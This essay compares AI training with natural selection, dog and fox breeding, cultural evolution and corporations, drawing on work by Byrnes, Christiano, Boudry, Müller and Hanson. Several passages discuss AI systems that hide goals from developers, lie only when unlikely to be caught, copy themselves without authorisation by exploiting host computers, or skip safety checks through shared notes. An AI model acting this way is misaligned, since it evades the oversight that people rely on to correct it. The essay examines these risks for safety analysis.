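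In this story, Ev stands for the programmers, and a human lifetime stands for training. Ev designed every drive on purpose, but she still did not foresee what people would come to care about. Some modern people will not walk under a ladder, and some care a great deal about where Jupiter is in the sky. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it. She gave people a drive to explore so that they would learn about their surroundings, and it now keeps some of them indoors playing video games.

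Pope and Byrnes disagree less here than they seem to. Most of Ev's surprises can be traced to a drive she installed, as Pope would expect, but she could not work out in advance what each drive would lead to in a world full of things that did not exist yet. Pope replies that developers have much more control than Ev. They choose the training data as well as the reward, and they can correct a model while it learns, which Ev never did after she left. Byrnes thinks that AI systems will eventually act on their own and invent technologies without detailed human approval, which would put developers in Ev's position. Her story is a good warning about such systems, but a weaker one about a model that developers watch closely and replace every few months.

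### Drives that a model may lack

The four-year-old also has help that an AI system might not. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes argues that people have an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. It makes the girl feel good when someone paying attention to her seems pleased, and bad when that person seems displeased. It also works when she only imagines what the other person would think, so she may go on sharing, and be proud of it, after her father leaves the room.

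Byrnes contrasts her with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the robot follows a rule. He expects the robot to acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules" rather than pride in following them, and to be deceptive and ruthless underneath. If he is right, parents who praise a child are relying on a drive they did not have to create, and the success of ordinary upbringing is weak evidence of what the same praise would do to a machine.

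There is reasonable evidence that brains contain innate social drives, though not for this particular one. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's theory that the brain has a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a mostly fixed steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and supplies the rewards. Survival and reproduction come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution added earlier rewards for things like warmth, play and company. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as the theory would predict if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there. Catherine Dulac's laboratory found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives mice to seek company. But loneliness in mice is very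 different from pride in people. Fixed circuits also have to respond somehow to ideas that a person learns, such as "colleague", and the Asterisk article acknowledges that Byrnes's account of how they do this is not fully worked out.

Whether an AI system would lack Approval Reward depends on how developers build it. Language models imitate people, who have the drive, and Byrnes agrees that the models behave to some extent as though they had it too. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes does not take a side, because he expects AGI to come from agents that learn mainly by reward, as a brain does, rather than from language models. Such agents would lack the drive unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. His pessimism is therefore mainly about systems unlike today's leading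 models, although it becomes more relevant to those models as developers rely more on reward and less on imitation.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what could go wrong if developers tried to copy human social drives into an AI. An AI that got reward only from other people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. An AI might also care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Approval Reward is meant to prevent the forced drugging by making the AI respect what people want, but its effect may depend on the chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. An AI far more capable than the people around it might never have reason to picture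 being found out.

Byrnes also gives evidence for the other side. People want to look good in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they couldn't trick however much power they had over other people. Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee grew up among equals and never had absolute power. Human learning offers billions of examples of children acquiring values, and none of those children grew up to be vastly more capable than everyone else put together.

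## Animal breeding and domestication as the closer comparison

Dog breeders cannot change what an individual puppy enjoys, but they choose which dogs have puppies. Over enough generations, this changes what dogs enjoy. AI developers also choose what to reward. This choice has no counterpart in natural selection and only a weak one in childhood, because parents cannot choose what a child's brain finds rewarding. If a boy enjoys hitting his sister, his parents can only make the consequences unpleasant.

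### Breeding people for friendliness

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) calls natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training, mainly because people can deliberately shape training, and argues that breeding is a closer one. He imagines a programme that breeds humans for friendliness and for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. He thinks the people it produced would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully at every stage, he thinks it might break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

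That last claim depends on each generation of breeders coming from the stock that the previous one bred, so that nobody has to judge a being much cleverer than themselves. Christiano expects AI training to work similarly. He sees no need for a big jump from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training as ability gradually rises. In an earlier exchange about MIRI's views, he said that a system nearly as capable as the one being trained could help guide the training. He also thought that docility was an easier target than concern for some particular complex thing, and that people might already be able to breed docile superhumans with existing basic methods.

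Nobody has tried this, so the argument depends on intuition, and Christiano calls its conclusion tentative. In the same essay, he says there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will disempower humanity. He also accepts that, above some level of ability, systems with a very wide range of motives would score well in training, because scoring well lets a system keep its influence. This is a problem for the breeding argument, because a breeder who selects on behaviour could not tell such systems apart. Christiano answers that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance.

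A LessWrong post written in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book develops the comparison with dogs. Breeders created surroundings in which certain behaviour led to puppies, and dogs adapted to those surroundings. The breeders were not selecting for reproductive success in general. The post therefore argues that dogs should be judged by how closely they match what their breeders wanted, which they do fairly well, rather than by whether they pursue genetic fitness. For the same reason, it argues against judging a language model by whether it pursues reward in every possible situation.

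The author admits that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might not be safe. It could love having an owner and still replace humans with owners that played with it and cared for it more devotedly than any person could. It might then ignore the humans, alter them by force or kill them. The author replies that anyone breeding dogs towards superintelligence would have plenty of time to breed them for better goals as well. That may be right, but the breeder would first have to notice the problem, which might be hard because, in an ordinary house, a dog that wants an owner behaves much like one that wants its owner to flourish.

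### Foxes from the fur farms

The best-known experiment in breeding for friendliness began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, where the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to reproduce domestication in silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, Belyaev's team started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and bred only foxes that responded to a human experimenter in a friendly way, for instance by whining and wagging their tails. About 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation became parents.

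Selection as strict as this can work fast. Breeders estimate its effect with a simple rule:

change in the average per generation = heritability × selection differential

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on through their genes. The selection differential is the gap between the parents' average and the average of their whole generation. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the tamest 20% of females about 1.4, so the selection differential is about 1.7. If heritability is one third, the average fox would become tamer by nearly 0.6 standard deviations per generation, and after five generations it would probably be tamer than any of the 130 founders.

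The team put the friendliest foxes in a class it called "elite". They sought out people, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment with Belyaev, reports in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that elites made up 2% of the domesticated foxes in the sixth generation, 35% by the 20th and about 70% by the time of the article.

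A separate comparison, described in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025), suggests that the difference is largely genetic. Researchers tested 12 to 19 offspring of a line selected for tameness for more than 30 generations, along with 9 or 10 ordinary Finnish farm foxes. The selected foxes were more willing to eat near a person and to take food from a hand. They also had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood before and after someone caught and restrained them. Hybrids of the two lines fell in between, as expected if the difference is genetic. The groups were small, but the result agrees with what Belyaev's team saw.

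The cortisol results suggest that selection worked partly by reducing fear. A fox that is unafraid and likes attention will pass a test of tameness whether or not it cares what happens to the tester. Belyaev wanted tame foxes, so by his own standard the result diverged little from his goal. Christiano's imaginary breeders want more than tameness, and the foxes give little evidence about whether breeding would produce it.

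In 2020 the evolutionary biologist Kathryn Lord and her colleagues objected that Belyaev had not started with wild animals. Genetic tests traced his foxes to eastern Canada and probably to a fur farm on Prince Edward Island, according to ScienceAlert. Canadian farmers had also tried to breed foxes with unusual coats, including ones with white spots. Belyaev's foxes became famous partly for changes that nobody had selected for, such as floppy ears, curly tails and altered coats, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. Some of these traits may already have been present in the founders. Lord and colleagues concluded that researchers had overstated both the experiment's results and the syndrome. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), a published comment on their paper, replies that their criteria were too strict and that a small core of shared traits remains. It agrees that little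 evidence shows the genes for tameness also cause the other changes.

The objection weakens the behavioural result less. Farmers had bred the founders' ancestors in captivity for about 50 years, but *Human Social Evolution* notes that most of the original foxes were still aggressive towards people, afraid of them, or both. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* infers from the rapid change in the first ten generations that selection was acting on genetic variation the founders already had. The experiment therefore shows that selection can quickly make an existing disposition common, but not that it can create a new one.

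Starting with farm-bred foxes may even make the experiment a better comparison with AI. After pre-training, a language model can imitate both friendly and hostile people, because its training data contains many examples of both. Post-training makes the friendly behaviour more common, much as Belyaev did by breeding the few foxes that came to the front of the cage.

### Dogs and wolves

Dogs have a much longer and less controlled history of domestication. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* dates their origin from grey wolves to at least 15,000 years ago. The LessWrong post cites their smaller adrenal glands, lower resting cortisol and strong response of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see a human face. It adds that many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and that most of those that do were selected for aggression.

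Breeding may not account for all of these differences. *Selection for tameness* follows earlier work by the same researchers, which found that gene activity differs between the brains of dogs and wolves. But they point out that comparing a domestic animal with its wild relatives cannot separate the effects of genes from those of surroundings and experience, so they turned to foxes, whose conditions they could control. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reviews studies of how animals use the signals people give them. Dogs are good at this, but so are some wolves, dolphins and seals that have had long and close contact with people, so the skill does not require a history of domestication.

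A good family dog has friendly ancestors and spent its puppyhood among people. Nobody has shown how much of its behaviour depends on each, so dogs are weaker evidence than the foxes of what breeding alone can do. Dogs also fit Pope's analogy with within-lifetime learning. Gradient descent partly resembles both breeding and upbringing, since developers use it to build a model's general abilities and to correct its behaviour in particular cases.

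### Domesticated and feral AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI development is already a case of natural selection. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. AI systems meet all three if companies keep and copy the successful ones. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies and governments adopt whatever works best. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so he thinks the agents that spread will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

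In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that cocker spaniels also meet Lewontin's conditions, which don't specify who or what does the selecting. When people breed dogs for meekness and obedience, aggressive dogs leave fewer puppies, and the result is close to the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection, but the three conditions also cover selection by breeders.

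Boudry and Friederich borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, traits pass from parents to offspring with small random changes, and nobody directs the process. Technology is less Darwinian. Companies copy ideas from rivals as well as from their own earlier products, and engineers make large changes because they can partly predict the effects. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is foresight, particularly in deciding which variants to keep. Even if all the variation were random, an intelligent selector could steer the outcome.

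Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral by who controls reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so cats are at best partly domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not come from GPT-4 making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. An AI system would go feral if it began to copy itself without supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied, blind selection could begin, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

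"Domesticated" does not mean "safe" in this scheme. An army that selects AI systems for lethality fully controls their reproduction, as did the people who bred dogs to fight. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, criticise definitions of domestication that focus on human control and usefulness. Selection under domestication was often unplanned. Early herders probably killed the most dangerous males for their own safety, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* describes how this would have made herds tamer without anyone intending it. A company may likewise produce a flattering chatbot unintentionally, if users prefer flattery and the company trains on their preferences. Boudry and Friederich could still call that domestication, even though the developers would be selecting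 for a trait they had not thought about.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a clever system could pretend to be docile to survive selection. They answer that such a system must already be selfish, so its pretence cannot explain how selfishness evolved. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but a system can have other reasons to deceive. If training leaves it with any goal its developers would want to remove, and the system knows this, it has a reason to hide the goal. Boudry and Friederich leave aside the argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gain power, so they do not answer the version of the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

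Boudry and Friederich have a better case on market pressure. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. They acknowledge that AI can go wrong in many more ways than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, which makes it harder to regulate. But the example still shows that competition selects for whatever customers and the law reward, which need not be ruthlessness.

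### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels ask what would happen if AI systems' components, learning rules and conditions of use could all evolve. In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as fit and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish copying then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

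In Tierra, an artificial world inside a computer, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no human decides which should succeed. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites. None of these programs was anywhere near human intelligence, which supports the claim that evolving AI could be dangerous well before it matched people. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives a biological example, the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a brain.

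Müller and colleagues also object to the comparison with livestock. They say that breeders have selected for traits that do not affect human control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species. The point about intelligence is strong, but the claim about livestock is too broad. Belyaev selected only for tameness, and herders who killed dangerous males were also selecting for controllability. The worry is better put as a conflict between two criteria, because developers want systems that are both more capable and more obedient, and greater capability may make obedience harder to check.

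Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill does not automatically bring a wish to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it could do little with such a wish. An agent that writes software and uses the internet would be a harder test.

Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about who does the selecting. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and alter it. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry, because users, platforms and criminals may select for engagement, for evading filters or for skill at attack. Boudry points out that thousands of separate breeders, often with no conscious plan, produced medieval crops and dogs, and that varied tastes may prevent any one type from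 taking over. If a criminal adapts a model for fraud, Boudry would blame the criminal rather than blind evolution. Both descriptions can be correct, because the adapted model closely matches the criminal's aims but is far from what its original developer wanted.

How close AI is to an ecosystem scenario depends partly on how one describes current research. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write a modified version of one, and tests the result. The agents also improve the code they use to improve themselves. Müller and colleagues see such methods as moving gradually towards open-ended evolution. Boudry replies that the agents succeed or fail mainly by how well they solve two sets of programming problems that people chose. By his criterion this is still breeding, even though the agents rewrite themselves.

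Boudry condensed these arguments into a PNAS commentary, which called Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's view of how close the danger is "overstated". In July, their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) responded that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems from the outside and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but they worry that it opens a route to the ecosystem scenario, and they think the possible harm is grave enough to justify precautions now.

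Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* points out that breeders selected dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genes. Ignorance of the mechanism did not prevent success, but a rare failure can do more harm in AI than in breeding. A farmer who unknowingly breeds a vicious bull may lose a farmhand, and can then cull the bull and try again. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of missing it, but it would happen about a hundred times in a hundred million conversations with the public.

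Boudry also doubts the value of a general appeal to precaution, because avoiding a technology has its own downsides. But the two sides favor similar policies. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Müller and colleagues want complete human control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026) note in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone makes it measurable.

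### What breeders have never had to do

The breeding analogy works best where the breeder can see the trait that matters. A MIRI staff member, giving a personal view, answered Christiano's argument with the example of a tiger's coat. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so there was little selection against the colour. Selection acts only on differences the selector can detect. Deliberate breeding has similar failures. People who bred pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems.

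The same writer pointed out that a dog breeder starts with a dog, and its puppies vary in fairly predictable ways, while an AI system could be strange in many more ways. One critic replied that gradient descent is far more precise than breeding, since no breeder could get a dog to speak perfect English. But as with the coloured doors, this precision helps only where developers know which examples to add. Selecting against bad behaviour could even make it harder to find. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control a population's reproduction will select for ways of escaping that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Developers who retrain a model each time they catch it lying may produce a model that does not lie, or one that lies only when it is unlikely to be caught.

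Dogs are also a biased sample of what breeding can do, because people have captured animals of many species and domesticated few of them. *Shared reproductive disruption* attributes this partly to captivity, which causes stress in most wild animals, and stressed mothers have fewer and less healthy young. The animals that did well probably already had traits that suited them to life among people. Critics accuse both sides of choosing whichever animal fits their conclusion. A language model has at least learned from human writing, which may make it more like a wolf that tolerates people than a zebra that does not. But no one knows which traits would make an AI system easy to domesticate, or whether today's models have them.

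The largest gap in the record is that no one has ever bred an animal cleverer than the breeder. Christiano proposes increasing capability gradually, with each new system overseen by friendly, slightly less capable ones. This could work, but small risks might add up. If each step had a 99% chance of preserving friendliness, and no later step could repair a failure, the chance of preserving it through 50 steps would be about 60%. The odds could be much better if overseers noticed and corrected earlier mistakes, or much worse if the overseers only appeared friendly, because they would be choosing their successors.

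If breeding is the right model, an AI system's goals will depend on what its developers select for and how long they keep selecting. The goals would diverge from what the developers intended wherever the selection criteria were careless or missed something important, and they would diverge further once humans stopped selecting. This would not require high intelligence. The change might be slow at first. A reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs are more aggressive than pets but still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Software might change faster, though, because it can copy itself in minutes, while a dog takes months to produce a litter.

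## Cultural evolution as the closer comparison

Cultural evolution works through copying. Animals inherit genes from their parents, but a person can pick up a habit from almost anyone, at any age, and pass it on the same day. The comparison with AI is tempting because AI systems can learn from one another as well as from human writing.

### How a norm outlives its childless followers

Researchers who study cultural evolution usually define culture as information that people pass on by teaching, learning and imitation, as Colleran explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016). It passes from parents to children, from other adults such as teachers to the young, and between peers. Judging every habit for oneself would be slow, so people often copy whoever seems successful or do what most of their neighbours do. They also make mistakes and improvise, so new variants keep appearing,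 and the ones people copy most become common.

The tendency to copy successful people presumably evolved because it usually helped the copier. But someone who imitates the best hunter cannot be sure which habits make the hunter successful, and may also adopt some that are useless or harmful.

A gene that reduces its bearers' number of children tends to disappear, because it can spread only through those children. An idea can also spread outside the family. Suppose a teacher with one child takes on 30 new pupils a year for 30 years, and one pupil in a hundred comes to share her preference for a small family. She has then passed it to nine pupils, which is more than the number of children in most large families.

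Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who helped found the field, suggested that competition for status could start this process. Most people can become parents, but only one can run a given company, and those who put off having children have more time to compete for the job. The people others copy will then tend to have small families. Their admirers may copy the long education and the ambition, and so have fewer children even if they didn't set out to. In one of the mathematical models that Colleran reviews, a preference for contraception spreads even against strong natural selection, provided people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to a large-family norm.

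### Why birth rates fell

The average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from almost five in 1950 to 2.2, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?*. In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that global fertility had probably fallen below the replacement rate, at which each generation is just large enough to replace the one before it. The United Nations does not expect this for another two decades, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

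Genetic change is too slow to explain the fall in fertility. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* lists 136 countries where women had more than five children on average in 1960. In 44 of them the rate has since fallen below replacement, which took about 47 years on average but only about 20 in Singapore, Hong Kong and South Korea. People who make the argument from evolution usually give contraception as their example, but modern contraceptives don't fully explain the fall. Albania's rate fell from about 6.5 to 2.0 between 1960 and 2002, even though the government banned contraception for the first 32 of those years.

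Demographers generally combine economic causes with the spread of new ideas, according to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*. The economic part is that parents have fewer children, and spend more on each, when most children survive and education pays. Itao (2026), in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, found two regular patterns in data from 237 countries and territories between 1800 and 2020. Before about 1950, most falling birth rates followed the first of these curves, and since then most have followed the second:

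births per 1,000 people × life expectancy ≈ 1,300

births per 1,000 people × exp(life expectancy / 17) ≈ 1,316

On the first curve, the birth rate falls from 32.5 to 26 as life expectancy rises from 40 to 50 years. On the second, it halves with every 12 extra years of life expectancy. Itao reproduces both curves with a model in which parents maximise what their children will produce over their lives. In the model, schooling is not worth its cost until life expectancy passes a threshold, after which births fall steeply. The model includes no copying between people. However, Iran and Kenya followed the steeper curve from the start, and Itao suggests that countries like these adopted schools, policies or attitudes from richer ones. The data are consistent with this suggestion but do not test it.

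A better test compares people in similar circumstances who have different neighbours. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, surveyed 1,995 women in 22 rural Polish communities with much the same religion, ethnicity and level of economic development. An increase of one standard deviation in a woman's own education was associated with 13% fewer children, and the same increase in her community's average education with 18% fewer, whatever her own education. Less-educated women had smaller families and better-educated friends where more of their neighbours had degrees. These results suggest copying. But the theory also predicts that women in educated communities will rely less on relatives and more on peers, and the survey found no sign of this. The survey also covered only one point in time, so some unmeasured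 local condition might explain part of the pattern.

The evidence from Africa is mixed. *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia* (Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues, 2011) reconstructed when each of 936 women in four villages first used modern contraception, over a period that included the earliest cases. If women copied their friends or neighbours, they should have started soon after them, but such contacts mattered only marginally. A woman's education, the number of children she already had and a religious norm predicted the timing better, although people learn religious norms from one another too.

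By contrast, *Social influence on women's contraceptive use* found that in eight Ugandan villages, each additional contact who used a particular method made a woman 1.23 times as likely to choose it. The study followed the villages over time and could separate influence from people's tendency to befriend others like themselves. But it measured contraception rather than family size, and Colleran notes that women in sub-Saharan Africa who use contraception often have more children than those who do not.

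Another theory gives relatives the main role. Your mother, unlike your colleagues, has a genetic interest in your having children, so norms may change when people move away for work and talk less to their families. Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006), in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, asked 379 women to imagine advising either a daughter or a friend about whether to get pregnant. When raising the child would be hard, women playing the mother had about a quarter of the odds of favouring pregnancy that women playing the friend had. This fits the theory, under which mothers should care more about whether a child would do well. But the women's written advice did not differ significantly between the two roles.

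Newson and colleagues argue that even a weak bias could have a large effect over time. If each generation's ideal family were 10% smaller than its parents' ideal, an ideal of five children would fall to about three after five generations.

Copying probably helped small families to spread, then, but it explains the beginning of the fall less well. Most of the models assume that high-status people already have fewer children, which is part of what needs explaining. The models also disagree with any assumption that the change must last. In one, by Martin Kolk and colleagues, large families eventually take over again if children faithfully copy their parents' preferences, because parents who want many children leave more copiers. Small families persist only if new ways of life that favour them keep appearing. (Whether low birth rates count as a failure by evolution's own measure is a separate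 dispute.)

### Why human abilities took off

Culture also matters to Soares's forecast of a "sharp left turn", which he models on the human rise from stone tools to spacecraft. Pope attributes the suddenness of that rise to culture and has estimated how much faster culture is than genes.

The estimate starts from Pope's 1.2 billion brain updates (2 a second × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years) for each step of natural selection. If only one part in 10,000 of what a person learns survives in other people, then

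1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

and culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do. This treats a brain update as worth about as much as a step of natural selection, and Pope thinks it is probably worth more. The answer also depends on the fraction that survives, which Pope assumed rather than measured. At one part in a billion, culture would be hardly faster than genes.

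On this account, human brains improved steadily, and the leap came when people could pass what they learned to the next generation. AI developers already put nearly all their computing power into training one large model directly, so they have no comparable loss of learning to fix. Pope does accept that a fast take-off could happen in other ways, for instance if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data. He considers the second riskier because it allows feedback loops that could move a system away from human values.

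Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that this history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals had many ways to pass on what they had learned or built. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing, so they seem suited to imitation. If passing on learning had such large benefits, and animals already had the means to do it, it is odd that those benefits went unused for so long.

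Kulveit suggests that the important event may have been the start of culture. Once each idea reached, on average, more than one new brain before its holder died, ideas could spread and compete independently of genes, and this second search found things like fire, language and trade. Children's unusual capacity to learn from adults might be a result of culture rather than its cause, since genes have had some ten thousand generations to adapt to culture. Kulveit compares treating this capacity as the cause to explaining chihuahuas by supposing that their wild ancestors had a surplus of loyalty.

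One commenter answered that the animal channels are much weaker than speech. Beavers inherit dams, but there is no evidence that they learn to improve on the ones they grew up with. This supports a version of Pope's claim, that animals lacked the ability to build on earlier learning. But we still cannot tell from the arithmetic whether the channel widened or a lucky discovery made it worth using. Kulveit concludes only that nobody understands the cause of the human leap well enough to rule out a similar one in AI.

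Kulveit also doubts that AI training wastes so little. If a user explains something new to GPT-4, a model from 2023, the explanation is lost when the user opens a new session. This is close to the situation Pope says animals were in before culture. Systems that keep notes and share them would avoid this problem.

### Learning from people and learning from one another

The analogy with culture has two versions, which lead to different forecasts. The first compares a model to a child who grows up among people and absorbs their norms. The second compares trained AI systems to adults, who keep passing habits and goals to one another.

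In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that evolution gave people drives such as affection and anger, but that most of what we call values, like justice or charity, are ideas that societies worked out to help large groups cooperate. Children are born without these ideas, so each generation has had to put them in a form that newcomers can learn. Language models train on the resulting text and understand the ideas well. If developers wanted a model to share people's innate drives, they would first have to work out how the brain's reward system operates. Millidge thinks developers mostly want the cooperative ideals, which are already in the training text.

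This is a good reason to expect models to know human values, but a model, like a child, can know a norm without holding it. The written record also contains fraud manuals and war propaganda, and it over-represents people who write a lot, much as the spread of small families gave extra weight to teachers. Even a model that faithfully absorbed its values from this record could end up with different values from those its developers wanted, because they did not write most of it.

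For the second use, Millidge imagines a world with trillions of competing AI systems. Millidge argues that human kindness came out of fierce competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Many people expect competition among AI systems to destroy every value except the drive to get more resources, but on this argument it might instead produce norms like ours, if the systems have roughly equal power, gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, since a rule such as "do not steal" is useful mainly to those who cannot.

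Millidge acknowledges that AI systems may not meet these conditions, since some might become far stronger than the rest, or clever enough to do the calculation every time. The first condition is also a problem for people, because if cooperation develops among agents of similar strength, systems much more capable than humans could be fair to one another and have little reason to cooperate with us.

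### Hanson on values that drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues that our descendants would come to have alien values even if nobody built advanced AI. His blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* assumes that culture can shape people in very different ways, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all three assumptions hold, people alive today may end up sharing the world with more powerful humans whose values they find strange.

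In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument seems to "prove way too much", because it applies to any descendants whom selection or training has changed. Some readers answered that people's desires are less pliable than an AI system's. Hanson sees much less difference than they do, because he thinks culture makes people quite pliable too.

The fall in birth rates supports him on speed, because a norm that had lasted for most of history changed within a lifetime. It supports him less on depth, because parents who have one child instead of five still love the child. Human descendants will presumably also inherit most of our reward circuitry, which limits how much culture can change them. An AI system has no such inheritance unless developers supply a substitute.

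The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, doubts that past people would be as horrified by modern values as Hanson thinks, at least after reflection. Aristotle, for example, might have come to agree that slavery is wrong. Carlsmith also thinks it is hasty to infer that AI systems will have humanlike values because they will train for humanlike jobs. But his main reply is that even if Hanson is right that human values, left alone, would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, this would be a reason to steer human values more, not to worry less about AI. Carlsmith admits some discomfort with this, because controlling what later generations care about has an ugly side even when the alternative is bad.

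Hanson also worries about drift among humans. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* describes a 2024 talk in which he said that the world now has fewer distinct cultures, and that famine and war eliminate fewer of the ones that work badly. Harmful norms can therefore last longer, and he counts falling fertility among the results. The post objects that if the Amish, who have large families, eventually replace everyone else, selection will have worked as usual. Hanson answered in the comments that we would still lose things we value. His point about variety may apply more strongly to AI, because a company can run a huge number of copies of one model, and if one copy is prone to a bad habit, the others probably are too.

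### Divergence without retraining

If culture is the right model, goals will diverge gradually, across a population rather than within any one system. This could happen without any change to the model's parameters. Suppose that many copies of an agent share a file of working tips, and one copy writes that a certain safety check is slow and that tasks go through without it. Agents that follow the tip finish sooner, so others are more likely to copy their notes. If the number of agents skipping the check starts at one and grows by 20% a day, it will pass a thousand in 38 days. A developer who tests a fresh copy of the model without the file will still find that it runs the check every time.

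A gradual change in this sense takes many steps, but not necessarily much time. People took decades to change their minds about family size because they had to grow up, meet one another and talk. Software can read a file in less than a second, so a similar change among AI systems could happen much faster. Developers who rely on this analogy would have to watch groups of systems at work over time, as well as test each model before release.

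They could also delete the file and restart every agent from its original parameters, a remedy no human society has had. This works as long as the habit exists only in places they control. Once agents have published their work and developers have trained the next model on it, the new parameters may contain the habit too.

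## Corporations as the closer comparison

A company can replace all its staff and carry on the same business. It owns property, signs contracts and may outlive its founders by centuries. Kuipers (2012), who thought the risk of a robot takeover very small, argued that corporations are artificial intelligent agents with which people already share the world.

The novelist Charles Stross popularised the idea in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2017). He called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn all the metal in the solar system into them. A company may set out to build electric cars or sell life insurance, but it needs revenue to do either, and if it makes no money, it goes bust or a rival buys it. Companies with very different purposes therefore all pursue revenue, and some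 lobby or bribe to get it. Stross accepts that real companies, unlike the paperclip maximiser, have several aims, including whatever the person in charge wants.

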